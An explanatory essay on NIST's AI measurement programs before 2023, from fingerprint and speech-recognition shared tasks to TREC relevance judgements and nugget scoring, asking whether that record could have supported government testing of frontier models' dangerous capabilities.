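# NIST's AI measurement programs before 2023 as a base for government testing of frontier models

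## What NIST is and what the question asks

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the United States government's measurement agency and part of the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. It calibrates instruments, runs time services, sells reference materials that laboratories use to check their equipment, and helps industry write technical standards. NIST isn't a regulator and can't license a product, fine a company or order a developer to hand anything over for testing, so a company that gives NIST an unreleased AI model does so voluntarily.

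Of NIST's five laboratories, the Information Technology Laboratory (ITL) is the one for computing. Its staff write cybersecurity guidance, keep a public database of software flaws, and test software that recognises fingerprints, faces, voices and text. The people who run those tests, the ITL evaluation staff, worked for many years in a unit called the Information Access Division. By July 2026 the unit was called the Technology Test and Evaluation Division.

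NIST dates its AI testing from the late 1960s, when it began to measure automated fingerprint identification systems. Since then it has designed and run "hundreds of evaluations of thousands of AI systems", according to *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft plan that NIST staff circulated before a workshop that June. The plan lists the fields as search, speech and language, computer vision, biometrics and robotics.

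The count is NIST's own and comes without a tally, though an appendix names many of the test series. It is plausible, since ten annual series with twenty entrants each would produce 100 evaluations and 2,000 entries in a decade. The count includes fingerprint matchers that few people in the 1960s would have called AI. What the tests measured matters more than how many there were. By NIST's account, they typically measured accuracy and robustness, which is whether accuracy holds up when the data are noisy or unfamiliar. The exceptions it notes are measurements of bias in face recognition and in search. NIST's long record is therefore mostly experience with measuring how often a system gets the right answer and under what conditions it stops doing so.

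### Metric, measurement method and evaluation

The 2021 draft has a short glossary, which NIST offers as working definitions for that document only. Three of its terms are useful here because NIST uses them more precisely than people usually do.

A *metric* is, "loosely speaking", a mathematical function that takes a system's outputs and returns a number or a category. For example, a fingerprint matcher gives each pair of prints a similarity score and declares a match above some threshold. One of the metrics in NIST's software is the rate of missed matches at a fixed rate of false alarms. In an invented example, a tester has 1,000 pairs of prints from the same finger and 100,000 pairs from different fingers. The tester sets the threshold so that the matcher wrongly accepts 100 of the 100,000, a false alarm rate of 0.1%. If the matcher rejects 30 of the 1,000 true pairs at that threshold,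 its miss rate is 30 / 1,000, or 3%. Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but increase false alarms, so a miss rate means little unless the false alarm rate is fixed.

A *measurement method* is the formally described process for taking the measurement. For the matcher, it covers who runs the software, whose prints they use, and who sets the threshold. The vendor could run the matcher on its own prints and send NIST the result, or NIST could run it on prints that the vendor has never seen. The metric is the same in both cases, but the numbers could be very different.

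An *evaluation* is a "formally defined, fully contained set of experiments" that includes the definition of the task, the data, the metrics and methods, descriptions of the systems, the results and the analysis. A fingerprint evaluation might run a dozen vendors' matchers on the same pairs of prints and produce a report that explains why half the matchers fail on smudged prints. A vendor's claim of a 3% miss rate, with none of this supporting material, is at most a measurement.

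These definitions would fit more than fingerprint tests. In a test of whether a language model can break into a computer, the metric would be the share of targets it breaks into, the method would cover the tools and the number of attempts it gets, and the evaluation would be the documented whole. NIST's vocabulary was therefore no obstacle to such a test, but the three definitions leave out construct validity, the degree to which a score measures the property it is said to measure. This is a fairly small worry with a fingerprint matcher, since missed matches are what a police force wants to know about (provided the test prints resemble the ones it collects). It is a large part of the problem with a model that solves break-in exercises, because the score may not reveal much about real attacks.

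A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier model evaluation is an attempt to find out what such a model can do, often before its developer releases it. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes work that includes testing whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and how capable they are in chemistry and biology. ITL's older tests started from a specific task. NIST's 2021 glossary ties an AI system to "a specific AI task", and a fingerprint matcher fits that description. It compares prints and returns a score, which can be checked because someone already knows which prints belong together. A frontier model comes with no such task, so the tester has to choose one, define success, and supply the prompts and tools that bring out the most the model can do, which is called elicitation. The score therefore partly reflects the tester's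 own work. A vendor of fingerprint matchers wants a high score and will tune its product to get it. In a test for a dangerous capability, an ability that could help cause severe harm, a high score is a cause for concern, and a low one may only mean that the tester didn't try hard enough.

### Dates and names

The unit that does this work at NIST has had three names in three years.

- **Late 1960s:** NIST, still the National Bureau of Standards, begins to test automated fingerprint identification.
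- **January 2023:** NIST publishes version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. It wrote the framework in 2021 and 2022, so the document belongs with the earlier record.
- **November 2023:** The Biden administration sets up the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) inside NIST.
- **June 2025:** Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turns it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
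- **By 30 September 2026:** NIST's website has it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* dates Lutnick's announcement to 3 June 2025 and the institute's founding to November 2023, under President Biden's executive order on AI. The announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, removed "safety" from the institute's name but kept the center within NIST and dangerous capabilities within its remit. It directed the center to make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

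The move to CAISSI followed an executive order. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) records that President Trump signed the order on 29 September 2026 to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Under the order, whose text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, federal agencies must use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" on their websites and in reports and other official papers, as far as the law permits. The careers page, which NIST last updated on 30 September, already uses the CAISSI name. On the same day NIST edited its general AI topic page, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), although the menu there still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

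Other sources fit that date. The new name appears in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a news item of 12 October. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, from later that month, the center is "recently renamed". On 24 November the center used the name itself when it asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). (An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help.)

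The order almost certainly prompted the new name, but this is inferred from the dates. No announcement of the name by NIST or the Commerce Department has come to light. The order also doesn't fully explain the wording. Replacing "AI" with "SI" in the old name gives "Center for SI Standards and Innovation", so somebody also rearranged the words, perhaps to keep the acronym close to the old one.

NIST also applied the new vocabulary to its older work. The page now titled *SI measurement and evaluation* describes the agency's history as hundreds of evaluations of thousands of "SI systems", a term that here includes the fingerprint matchers of the 1960s. The same page still refers to the future work of "the new US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute", which has since been renamed twice.

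The current list of duties in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* matches Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with one difference in substance. Lutnick had twice directed the center to work with the Information Technology Laboratory, once on voluntary standards for industry and once on international standards. The current list has "NIST staff" in both places. This may be only an editorial change, but the center's published duties no longer mention the laboratory, which has decades of testing experience.

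CAISI and ITL have been formally separate. According to its careers page, CAISI is a research unit that reports directly to the NIST Director, not through ITL. Slides for a March update by NIST (2026) also show the two as separate parts of the agency's AI work. CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, introduces the center, while the slide for ITL's AI program names Mark Przybocki, who co-wrote a paper on NIST's 2003 test of software that identifies which language a person is speaking. So at least one person from the older testing tradition still had a senior role in ITL's AI work more than two years after the institute opened.

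By the autumn of 2026 the center's place within NIST had become less certain. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to the CNA item. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in a story ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the administration had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Neither report affects the account of 2023 and 2024, the period that matters most here.

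### The question

NIST tested frontier models through the institute, which was part of NIST. The question here is whether the people who were at NIST before the institute was created could have tested them too.

Those people could run some test of a language model, so that isn't the question either. In 2024, after decades of scoring speech recognition and machine translation, NIST launched two evaluation programs of that general sort outside the institute, the NIST GenAI Challenge and Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA).

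The question is whether NIST's own staff, using the methods they had developed by January 2023, would have produced tests of *dangerous capabilities* at about the time the institute did. Timing matters because most competent measurement laboratories would probably produce such tests given ten years and a steady budget, but the tests are most useful before a model is widely available. The restriction to NIST's own staff matters as much, because the government filled the institute partly with recruits from AI safety organisations, AI companies and research groups. If ITL could have done the same work on the same schedule without them, the case for a separately recruited institute must rest on something other than technical need.

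The evidence on this question is indirect, because the government did set up the institute and we can't observe how 2023 would have gone without it. The evidence consists of what ITL had done before, what its evaluation staff chose to build once generative models arrived, what the institute built alongside them, and how the job went in countries that gave it to an existing measurement body.

A "base" for frontier testing could mean at least four things, and people who call NIST a good or poor base often mean different ones.

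**Methods** are ways of making a test fair and its results believable. NIST had many by 2021. One example comes from TrojAI, a program of IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency. Outside teams built detectors for hidden malicious behaviour in AI models, and NIST scored the detectors on data the teams never saw.

Whether NIST had the right people is harder to judge from documents. Someone who can design a sound test of face recognition knows a lot about sampling and error rates, but may know nothing about writing exploits or growing viruses. CAISI's careers page lists software engineers, AI researchers, and cybersecurity and biological security experts along with "experienced measurement scientists". The center evidently wants the measurement expertise NIST had always had, as one skill among several.

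**Money** means both how much funding there was and who controlled it. Other agencies paid for many of NIST's AI tests, and an agency that pays for a test usually has a say in what the test covers.

**Mandate** is the instruction to do this particular work. By 2021 the law already required NIST to advance research on measuring AI, including methods for evaluation and testing. It did not instruct NIST to examine a company's next model before release, or give it the power to demand the model. The institute and its successors never had that power either, and developers work with CAISI voluntarily.

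These four differ in how fast a government can supply them. A Commerce Secretary can issue a mandate in an afternoon and move money within a budget year if Congress agrees. Expertise takes longer, unless the agency hires people who already have it. If ITL lacked only money and a mandate in November 2023, its failure to test dangerous capabilities is weak evidence about what its staff could have done, because the government gave both to the institute instead. If ITL lacked the people, money and authority alone would not have been enough. ITL might have hired the same outsiders, but then the recruits would have made the difference, rather than the base NIST had already built. The fair comparison is to imagine the ITL evaluation staff in November 2023 with the institute's money and instructions, lacking only its outside recruits.

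## Shared tasks in speech and speaker recognition

Much of what the ITL evaluation staff knew about testing in 2023 came from earlier work on speech technology. In 1987 the agency, which took the name NIST a year later, began to score speech recognition software for the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research funder. In 1996 it added yearly tests of speaker recognition, the task of identifying who is talking. Both programs used the *shared task*, a test in which many teams run their systems on the same data under the same rules, and a referee scores every system the same way.

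The first speech tests were easy by later standards. People read aloud questions a naval officer might ask a database of ships, using a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. A second set of recordings contained spontaneous requests for flight information. Researchers concentrated on these two collections for several years before DARPA moved to a harder one based on the *Wall Street Journal*, as NIST's David Pallett reported in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results* (1992). Pallett records that the tests the following winter used vocabularies of 5,000 to more than 20,000 words for the newspaper sentences and fewer than 2,000 for air travel. The air travel tests also scored whether a system had understood the request.

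Radio and television news followed in the mid-1990s, which included music, background noise and changing microphones. NIST also tested telephone conversations, in which people mumble, interrupt each other and abandon sentences halfway. DARPA's program managers generally moved to harder speech once error rates on the current kind had fallen substantially.

### One cycle, step by step

The 2006 speaker recognition evaluation is a good example of how a cycle ran. The account here follows Przybocki, Martin and Le, in *NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation Chronicles*. (The first of them is the Mark Przybocki whose name was on the ITL slide twenty years later.)

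NIST began with a written evaluation plan that defined the task as deciding, given recordings of a target speaker, whether that person is talking in another recording. NIST called each such decision a trial. The plan offered 15 combinations of training and test recordings. Every team had to enter one of them, the core test, which used one person's half of a five-minute phone call for training and another such half for testing. NIST had offered 20 combinations the year before and dropped five that had attracted few teams.

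The Linguistic Data Consortium, a group at the University of Pennsylvania that collects and distributes recordings and text, next had people phone one another and recorded the calls. Teams developed their systems on speech from earlier years, then received the test recordings without the answers. Each team ran its software on its own computers and sent the output to NIST, which scheduled this part for April and May. For every trial, a system had to return a yes or no and a confidence score. NIST knew who was speaking on each recording, so it could mark the output against this *ground truth*, the answers a tester treats as correct.

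The test was not fully blind, because NIST reused some recordings from 2005 that returning teams had already handled. It did this to get enough English speakers with eight training conversations each. People who test language models call a more serious version of this problem *contamination*, in which test items end up in a model's training data and inflate its score.

NIST then scored every team with the same software. It also gave its scoring tools away, so teams could compute the official metric themselves on practice data. Deadlines were not strict. In the log for its March 2000 test on telephone speech, NIST (2000) records that a bug in one of BBN's runs was discovered the day after the first results went out. NIST relabelled that run "bbn1-bug", accepted corrected runs from BBN and AT&T over the next few days, and recomputed a result that depended on them. By 11 May it was on release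 1.4.

The cycle ended with a workshop, held in 2006 in San Juan, Puerto Rico, where teams explained what they had tried and what had failed. A record 39 organisations or teams had registered. Each could publish its own results but had agreed not to compare them directly with anyone else's, and NIST left team names out of its published graphs. Przybocki and colleagues explain that this let teams try risky methods without public embarrassment. The rules are sensible for a research program but poorly suited to a government that wants to know whether a particular company's model is dangerous.

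### Word error rate

The standard metric for speech recognition is the word error rate. A program lines up the system's output with a human transcript, the reference, and counts three kinds of error: substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I). With N as the number of words in the reference,

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N.

Here is an invented air travel request with a recogniser's attempt at it.

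| Reference | show | me | – | flights | from | Boston | to | Denver | on | Monday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | show | me | a | flight | from | Austin | to | Denver | – | Monday |
| Error | | | insertion | substitution | | substitution | | | deletion | |

The reference has nine words and the output has four errors, so the word error rate is 4 / 9, or about 44%. Inserted words count as errors but not as reference words, so a recogniser that outputs many extra words can score above 100%.

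Word error rate counts "flight" for "flights" the same as "Austin" for "Boston", though only the second error would send a traveller to the wrong airport. NIST examined this question of construct validity in 1998. In its test, systems searched about 100 hours of broadcast news for stories on a given topic, using either accurate transcripts or a recogniser's output. Scores ran from 0 to 1 and were higher when relevant stories ranked near the top. A University of Massachusetts team scored 0.567 on the accurate transcripts and 0.508 on a recogniser's text, a loss of about 10%. Search quality declined slowly as word error rates rose, so for finding news stories, word error rate made recognisers look worse than they were. A version of word error rate that concentrated on names tracked search quality more closely.

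Reference transcripts can also contain errors. NIST's *ASR Metrics*, a slide from the same line of work, gives a word error rate of 10.3% for the human-typed closed captions in a broadcast collection. Scoring a recogniser against those captions would count some correct words as errors. NIST scored recognisers against more careful transcripts.

### Misses, false alarms and what they cost

Speaker recognition has no transcript to compare, so systems are scored on misses and false alarms, as the fingerprint matcher was. Changing the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. The miss rate is the share of target trials that a system gets wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of impostor trials, in which someone else is talking, that it gets wrong.

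A *detection error trade-off (DET) curve* plots a system's miss rate against its false alarm rate at every possible threshold. The axes are stretched so that small error rates are easy to tell apart. Better systems have curves nearer the lower left corner. NIST introduced these curves in its 1996 evaluation, and they became standard for detection tasks.

A curve doesn't settle which system is better if two curves cross, or whether a team picked a good threshold. For that NIST used a *detection cost function*, which combines the two error rates according to how much each mistake matters:

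cost = (10 × miss rate × 0.01 + 1 × false alarm rate × 0.99) / 0.1.

A miss has a cost of 10 and a false alarm has a cost of 1. The 0.01 is the assumed chance that the target is speaking in any recording. It represents a possible use of the software, such as searching many calls for one person, and NIST did not match it to the share of target trials in the test. Dividing by 0.1 gives a useless system that always answers "no" a cost of 1.

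Suppose one system misses 10% of target trials and raises false alarms on 1% of impostor trials. Its cost is (10 × 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) / 0.1, or 0.199. A second system makes both mistakes 5% of the time. Its cost is (10 × 0.05 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) / 0.1, or 0.545. The second system's cost is nearly three times as high because these settings assume that 99% of trials are impostor trials, so its higher false alarm rate adds far more to the cost than its lower miss rate removes. With different weights the ranking could reverse. The weights are a judgement about how a system will be used, and NIST set them publicly in advance. In its 2021 plan, NIST still listed detection cost functions among its examples of accuracy measures for AI systems generally.

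In 2006 NIST added a measure of how accurate a system's confidence was. Teams could report a likelihood ratio for each trial, which is how many times more probable the recording is if the target is speaking than if someone else is. The penalty for a ratio *s* is log₂(1 + 1/*s*) on a target trial and log₂(1 + *s*) on an impostor trial. The final score is the mean of the average penalty on target trials and the average penalty on impostor trials. A ratio of 1 carries no information and receives a penalty of 1 on either kind of trial. Confident mistakes receive larger penalties, such as about 6.7 for reporting a ratio of 1/100 when the target is speaking.

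### Whether two systems really differ

In NIST's autumn 1997 test on telephone speech, BBN's recogniser had an overall word error rate of 44.9% and one from Carnegie Mellon had 45.1%, according to a results table from ISIP, a speech research group at Mississippi State University. BBN came first, but another hour of calls might have changed the order, and one can't tell from a ranking alone how likely that was.

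NIST used a paired test to compare two systems that had processed the same recordings. The test subtracts one system's errors from the other's on each passage. Hard passages raise both systems' error counts, so the subtraction removes much of the effect of that shared difficulty.

*Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms* (Gillick and Cox, 1989) describes two ways to test whether a difference between two systems' error rates is real. The simpler, McNemar's test, counts only the items that exactly one system got wrong. If system A alone fails on 30 words and system B alone fails on 50, the difference is probably real, because 80 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly only about 3% of the time. The test assumes that errors are independent. That's reasonable for isolated words, but in running speech an error on one word often causes an error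 on the next, because recognisers use context.

Gillick and Cox recommended a matched-pairs test for continuous speech, and NIST adopted a version of it. The tester divides the speech into segments long enough that errors in one are largely independent of errors in the next, then calculates the difference in errors between the two systems for each segment. If system A makes an average of 0.1 fewer errors per segment than system B over 400 segments, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is 1.2 / √400, or 0.06. The average difference divided by the standard error is about 1.7, which is below 1.96, the usual threshold for 5% significance. With 1,000 segments and the same average and standard deviation, the ratio would be about 2.6 and the difference would be significant.

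NIST built the matched-pairs test into a program, documented in NIST's *sc_stats* (1997), that compares recognisers run on identical data. In the 1998 broadcast news test, an IBM system had the lowest word error rate, 13.5%, but the matched-pairs test showed no significant difference between IBM and two of its rivals, Cambridge University and the French laboratory LIMSI. NIST's chart of the results circled the systems that did not differ significantly.

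### How far error rates fell

Word error rates on broadcast news fell quickly. The lowest rate was 27% in a 1995 pilot on a business radio program, and half that in 1998. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues describe in *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* how NIST used statistical procedures to select recordings for the later tests. But the material had changed since the pilot from one program to a mix of sources, so nobody can say exactly how much of the drop came from better software.

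The 1998 results also depended heavily on computing time. IBM's recogniser needed roughly 2,000 hours of processing for each hour of speech. NIST ran a second contest that limited processing to 10 hours per hour of speech, and the best system had an error rate of 16.1%, compared with 13.5% without the limit. Without both results, readers could not have judged whether someone with an ordinary computer could achieve the lower rate.

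Telephone conversation was much harder. According to ISIP's table, six teams in autumn 1997 had word error rates between 35.1% and 42.5% on calls between strangers from the Switchboard-II collection, and between 53.7% and 58.2% on calls between friends and relatives. About two decades after NIST's March 2000 test, researchers had reduced the error rate on its Switchboard portion to 4.3%. These are different conversations, so the results aren't one continuous series, but no plausible difference in difficulty accounts for a gap that size. The 4.3% overstates the progress, because a test set gradually stops being blind over twenty years of use. The researchers acknowledged that most of the speakers in the test also appear in the training data.

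Progress in speaker recognition was uneven. Przybocki and colleagues report that the performance of the best systems on landline calls hardly changed from 1998 to 2001, and that error rates rose in 2004 when NIST switched to more difficult recordings. In 2005, the best system had half the error rate of the best 2004 system at the point where the miss and false alarm rates are equal, and about one fifteenth as many false alarms at a 10% miss rate.

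The 2005 recordings were probably a little easier than the 2004 ones, but this accounted for only a small part of the gain. A couple of teams had kept their 2004 systems unchanged ("mothballed", in NIST's word) and ran them on the 2005 data, and the old systems did slightly better than they had the year before. This check takes very little effort, and it is useful whenever a tester replaces a test set and needs to know whether the new one is easier.

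### Did the tests cause the progress?

Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, credits the program manager Charles Wayne with restarting American government funding for speech and language research in the mid-1980s. Funding had dried up after the engineer J. R. Pierce dismissed much of the work as glamour and deceit. Wayne made regular evaluation a condition of funding, which gave funders results to check. Church thinks no other kind of program could have won funding at the time.

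Shared tasks were unpopular. Researchers complained that it was like being back in first grade, and people on the buying side objected that no amount of measurement would turn water into gasoline. *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) reports the linguist Mark Liberman's explanation of why the tasks worked anyway. Funders could see progress from year to year. Researchers who had resented two tests a year began testing themselves every hour, making small changes and keeping those that lowered the error rate. The exchange of ideas also became valuable enough that groups joined without funding.

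The hourly testing is the most convincing part, because it is a specific change in how people worked and it needed an automatic metric. The broader claim, that machine learning has succeeded mainly in fields that ran shared tasks, may be true, but it is weak evidence that the tasks caused the success. Shared tasks are easy to organise in fields where a computer can check the answer, and those are also the fields where a system can learn from examples. Computers also became far faster over the same decades, and the shared tasks came with free data and often with DARPA money. NIST ran its speaker tests every year from 1998 to 2001 and the best landline results barely moved, so testing alone was not enough. Shared tasks probably sped up progress that other things made possible.

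The main objection is that teams learn to do well on the test rather than in real use. Church and Hestness call the difference in performance "Godfrey's gap", after Jack Godfrey, who noticed how much worse systems did on sponsors' real problems than in academic contests. According to a 2000 ISIP slide, error rates in the field were typically two to four times those in an evaluation. Church and Hestness mainly blame the assumption that test data will resemble training data. They also complain that published leaderboards rarely have error bars (a fault NIST had largely avoided) and that researchers now compete on scores in their papers with little interest in why a method works.

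As a partial remedy, NIST and its sponsors kept changing the test material. In a later series on finding keywords in speech, they switched to a new language every year, according to NIST's *Past Projects*, so teams couldn't spend years tuning their systems to a language they hadn't been told about. This guards against tuning to particular data, but it doesn't fix a metric that measures the wrong thing.

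### What carries over to generative models

Much of this applies to language models with little change. If two models attempt the same 200 break-in exercises, McNemar's test applies directly to the exercises that only one of them solves. Because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, testers would have to run each exercise several times and compare the models' success rates exercise by exercise, using the matched-pairs test. Last year's model can fill the role of the mothballed system and be run on this year's exercises, provided its developer still makes it available. The 1998 limits on computing time matter even more now, since a model given ten times the computing budget may solve problems it otherwise fails. Anyone who screens models for dangerous capabilities also has to decide how much worse it is to miss one than to raise a false alarm, a judgment testers had to write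 down to use NIST's cost function.

The division of labour in these evaluations carries over less well to testing frontier models. The teams ran their own systems and worked for months to get the best score out of them. NIST never had to do this, so its speech staff got practice in refereeing evaluations but little in eliciting a system's best performance.

The scoring depended on each item having one correct answer, which was the caller's identity in speaker recognition and a transcript in speech recognition. When people talked over each other, a single transcript could not put the words in one agreed order, so for years the community declared such passages "not scoreable". Fiscus, Ajot and colleagues, of NIST, note that this mattered little for news or phone calls but excluded a very large part of the speech in meetings from scoring. NIST later added a program to its toolkit that could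 align several speakers at once.

That repair was possible because every speaker had still said particular words. A language model can summarise a report well in many ways that share few words, and most of those summaries would count as failures if scored by word error rate against a single reference summary. Break-in exercises mostly avoid this problem, since the model either retrieves a hidden file or doesn't. Advice on growing a virus is harder to score. Two correct answers might describe different procedures, and a wrong answer might differ from a right one by a single temperature, so only someone who knows the laboratory work can tell which is which.

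## Human relevance judgements in the Text REtrieval Conference

Search raises the same difficulty as summaries, because many different lists of documents can serve a reader equally well. NIST has worked on this since 1992 in the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly set of shared tasks in text search that included the 1998 search of broadcast news. For each request, a person reads documents and decides which ones are relevant. TREC uses these relevance judgements as its ground truth.

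### The Cranfield model

TREC's method goes back to the Cranfield experiments, which Cyril Cleverdon ran on indexing systems in the 1960s. A Cranfield test collection has a fixed set of documents, a set of *topics*, and judgements of which documents are relevant to each topic. A topic describes what someone wants to know, usually at more length than a search query. A search system returns a ranked list of documents for each topic, and software compares the list with the judgements. Two common measures are precision, the share of retrieved documents that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant documents that are retrieved.

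Ian Soboroff, who works at NIST but gives his own views in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024), lists the assumptions behind the evaluation model. It assumes that documents and requests don't change, that someone has labelled every document for every topic, and that the assessor's opinion represents that of users in general. It also assumes that a document is relevant if it is about the topic, whatever the reader has already seen, so ten near-copies of one article count as ten successes.

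None of these assumptions quite holds for real searching, but they let a researcher with a finished collection score a new search method in minutes, without asking anyone to read documents.

The first assumption to fail is that assessors label every passage for relevance to each topic. TREC's 2024 collection had about 113 million passages. At ten seconds per passage, one assessor working nonstop would take about 36 years to finish one topic.

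### Pooling

TREC's solution is to have assessors read only the documents that the competing systems rank highly. Here is an invented example with three systems and a pool depth of three.

| Rank | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d1 | d2 | d5 |
| 2 | d2 | d4 | d2 |
| 3 | d3 | d1 | d6 |
| *4 (below the cut)* | *d7* | *d6* | *d8* |

1. Each team runs its system on the topic and sends NIST a ranked list.
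2. NIST takes the top three documents from each list, which gives nine entries.
3. It removes duplicates, leaving a pool of six documents, d1 to d6.
4. The person who wrote the topic reads all six and marks d1, d2 and d4 as relevant.
5. Every other document counts as not relevant, including d7 and d8, which nobody has read.
6. Software scores the lists. Precision in the top three is 2/3 for system A, 3/3 for B and 1/3 for C.

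In 2024 one track, TREC's name for a task with its own rules, pooled the top 20 passages for each topic from 77 runs, where a run is one system's output for all the topics. That could have produced 1,540 passages per topic, but the lists overlapped so much that the average pool in the fully manual part of the test held 332. Judging even these smaller pools is expensive. Soboroff estimates that a track usually requires six contractors for two to four weeks, plus training, supervision and software.

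### Objections to pooled judgements

Suppose a fourth system is tested a year later and returns d2, d9 and d1, where d9 is a relevant document that none of the earlier systems found. The system's precision should be 3/3, but nobody has judged d9, so it counts as not relevant and the system scores 2/3. Pooled judgements therefore favour systems that contributed to the pool.

Researchers can estimate the size of this bias by removing one team's contribution and scoring that team as an outsider. In the example, only system B had d4 in its top three. Without B in the pool, nobody would have read d4, and B's precision would have fallen to 2/3. The bias is smaller in real pools because they draw on dozens of systems. According to Soboroff, an average of 11 systems retrieved each relevant document in TREC's 1999 tests, compared with 3 for each irrelevant one, so removing one team usually loses few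 relevant documents. Soboroff cites several earlier studies that found pooled judgements useful for outside systems too, provided the collection meets certain conditions.

That reply works for systems that resemble the ones in the pool. It is weaker for a system that is good in a new way, because assessors have not read the relevant documents that only that system finds. The problem is worse in very large collections, where assessors can find thousands of relevant documents for a topic and still not know how many they have missed.

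Another objection is that researchers who later used the collections tended to compare new methods with weak baselines. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat, Webber and Zobel, 2009) examined a decade of published results on TREC collections. Many papers reported significant gains, but because of the weak baselines, scores showed no upward trend. In a hypothetical case, a researcher publishes an improvement from 0.20 to 0.24, although a TREC entrant had scored 0.30 on the same topics years earlier.

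The judgements didn't cause this problem, and comparing new methods with the best earlier result would fix it. But the finding does show what a live shared task adds to a reusable data set, since a team at TREC is compared with all the other participants, while a researcher working alone with an old collection chooses the baseline.

### When assessors disagree

People disagree about which documents are relevant. Harter (1996), in *Variations in relevance assessments and the measurement of retrieval effectiveness*, complained that researchers had long known this but had almost never studied how it affected their scores. A TREC ranking would mean very little if a different assessor's judgements would have put the systems in a different order.

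To study this, one needs a measure of how far two rankings agree. The usual one is *Kendall's tau*, which looks at every pair of systems and asks whether both rankings put them in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

If one assessor's judgements rank four systems A, B, C, D and another's rank them A, C, B, D, the rankings agree on five of the six pairs of systems and disagree on one, B and C. Tau is then (5 − 1) / 6, or about 0.67. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The share of pairs that change order is (1 − tau) / 2, which is 5% when tau is 0.9.

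Ellen Voorhees of NIST ran the experiment that Harter had found missing. She had two more assessors judge documents for topics from an earlier TREC, then built many alternative answer keys by varying whose judgements she used for each topic. Each pair of assessors agreed on only 42% to 49% of the documents that at least one of them called relevant. Yet the system rankings from different keys had an average tau of about 0.94, which means that roughly 3% of system pairs swapped order. Voorhees (1998) concluded that comparisons between systems were stable "despite substantial differences in relevance judgments".

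The ranking of systems stays stable across assessors because a strict assessor marks fewer documents relevant for every system, which lowers all the scores together. Averaging over dozens of topics removes much of the remaining noise. This stability applies only to the order of the systems, since the scores themselves did change with the assessor. It also depends on the assessors' errors being unrelated to which system retrieved a document.

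### What TREC was worth

In 2010 RTI International, a nonprofit research institute, published an economic study of TREC that NIST had commissioned. RTI used surveys and interviews to ask people who worked on search how much TREC's data and methods had saved them, then compared the total savings with what NIST and its partners had spent. It estimated a return of $3.35 to $5.07 for every dollar spent. It also credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search engines between 1999 and 2009.

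The benefit figures rest on respondents' own estimates of what they would have spent without TREC, and people who had found it useful were probably more likely to respond. The figures are also given to more decimal places than a survey can support. The claim about web search is even weaker, because search companies had their own data and engineers, and good reasons to improve anyway. Still, TREC quite plausibly paid for itself, since one set of judgements saved many laboratories from making their own.

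### Scoring written answers

In 2024 TREC added a track for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection and a language model uses the results to write an answer with citations. Entrants received 301 topics from Bing's search logs, and their systems could write up to 400 words on each. To limit contamination, the organisers collected the topics shortly before the deadline, although the models had probably seen many of the web passages in training.

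Because an answer of this kind has no reference text to match, the organisers revived a scoring method that NIST had used in TREC's question answering track in 2003. An assessor reads the relevant documents and lists the facts that a good answer might contain, called *nuggets*. Nuggets that a good answer must contain are "vital", and the rest are "okay". The assessor then reads each answer and marks which nuggets it contains, however they are worded.

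*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a query about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade. Five of the query's nuggets follow, with the labels for one answer.

| Nugget | Importance | In the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Captured and sold slaves to Europeans | vital | yes |
| Waged wars to capture more slaves | vital | no |
| Exchanged slaves for firearms | vital | partly |
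| Involvement was crucial for the trade's scale | vital | yes |
| Trade led to increased internal slavery | okay | partly |

The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully contains. If these five were the whole list, the score would be 2 / 4, or 0.5. An answer can word a nugget differently and still get credit, which word error rate does not allow. The score counts only the nuggets an answer contains, so a false sentence does not lower it. TREC checks separately whether the cited passages support each sentence.

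Pradeep and colleagues report that NIST's assessors needed about two and a half hours per topic to write a nugget list from scratch, and about an hour to edit a draft from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The assessors could judge only 45 of the 146 runs, on 56 of the 301 topics.

The organisers compared the assessors' results with those of a fully automatic process, in which a language model wrote the nuggets and marked the answers. The two ranked the runs similarly. Tau was 0.887 where people had edited the model's nuggets and 0.727 where they had written their own. The lower figure comes from only 20 topics, which explains part of the gap. Editors may also have stayed close to the model's draft, which would inflate the higher figure.

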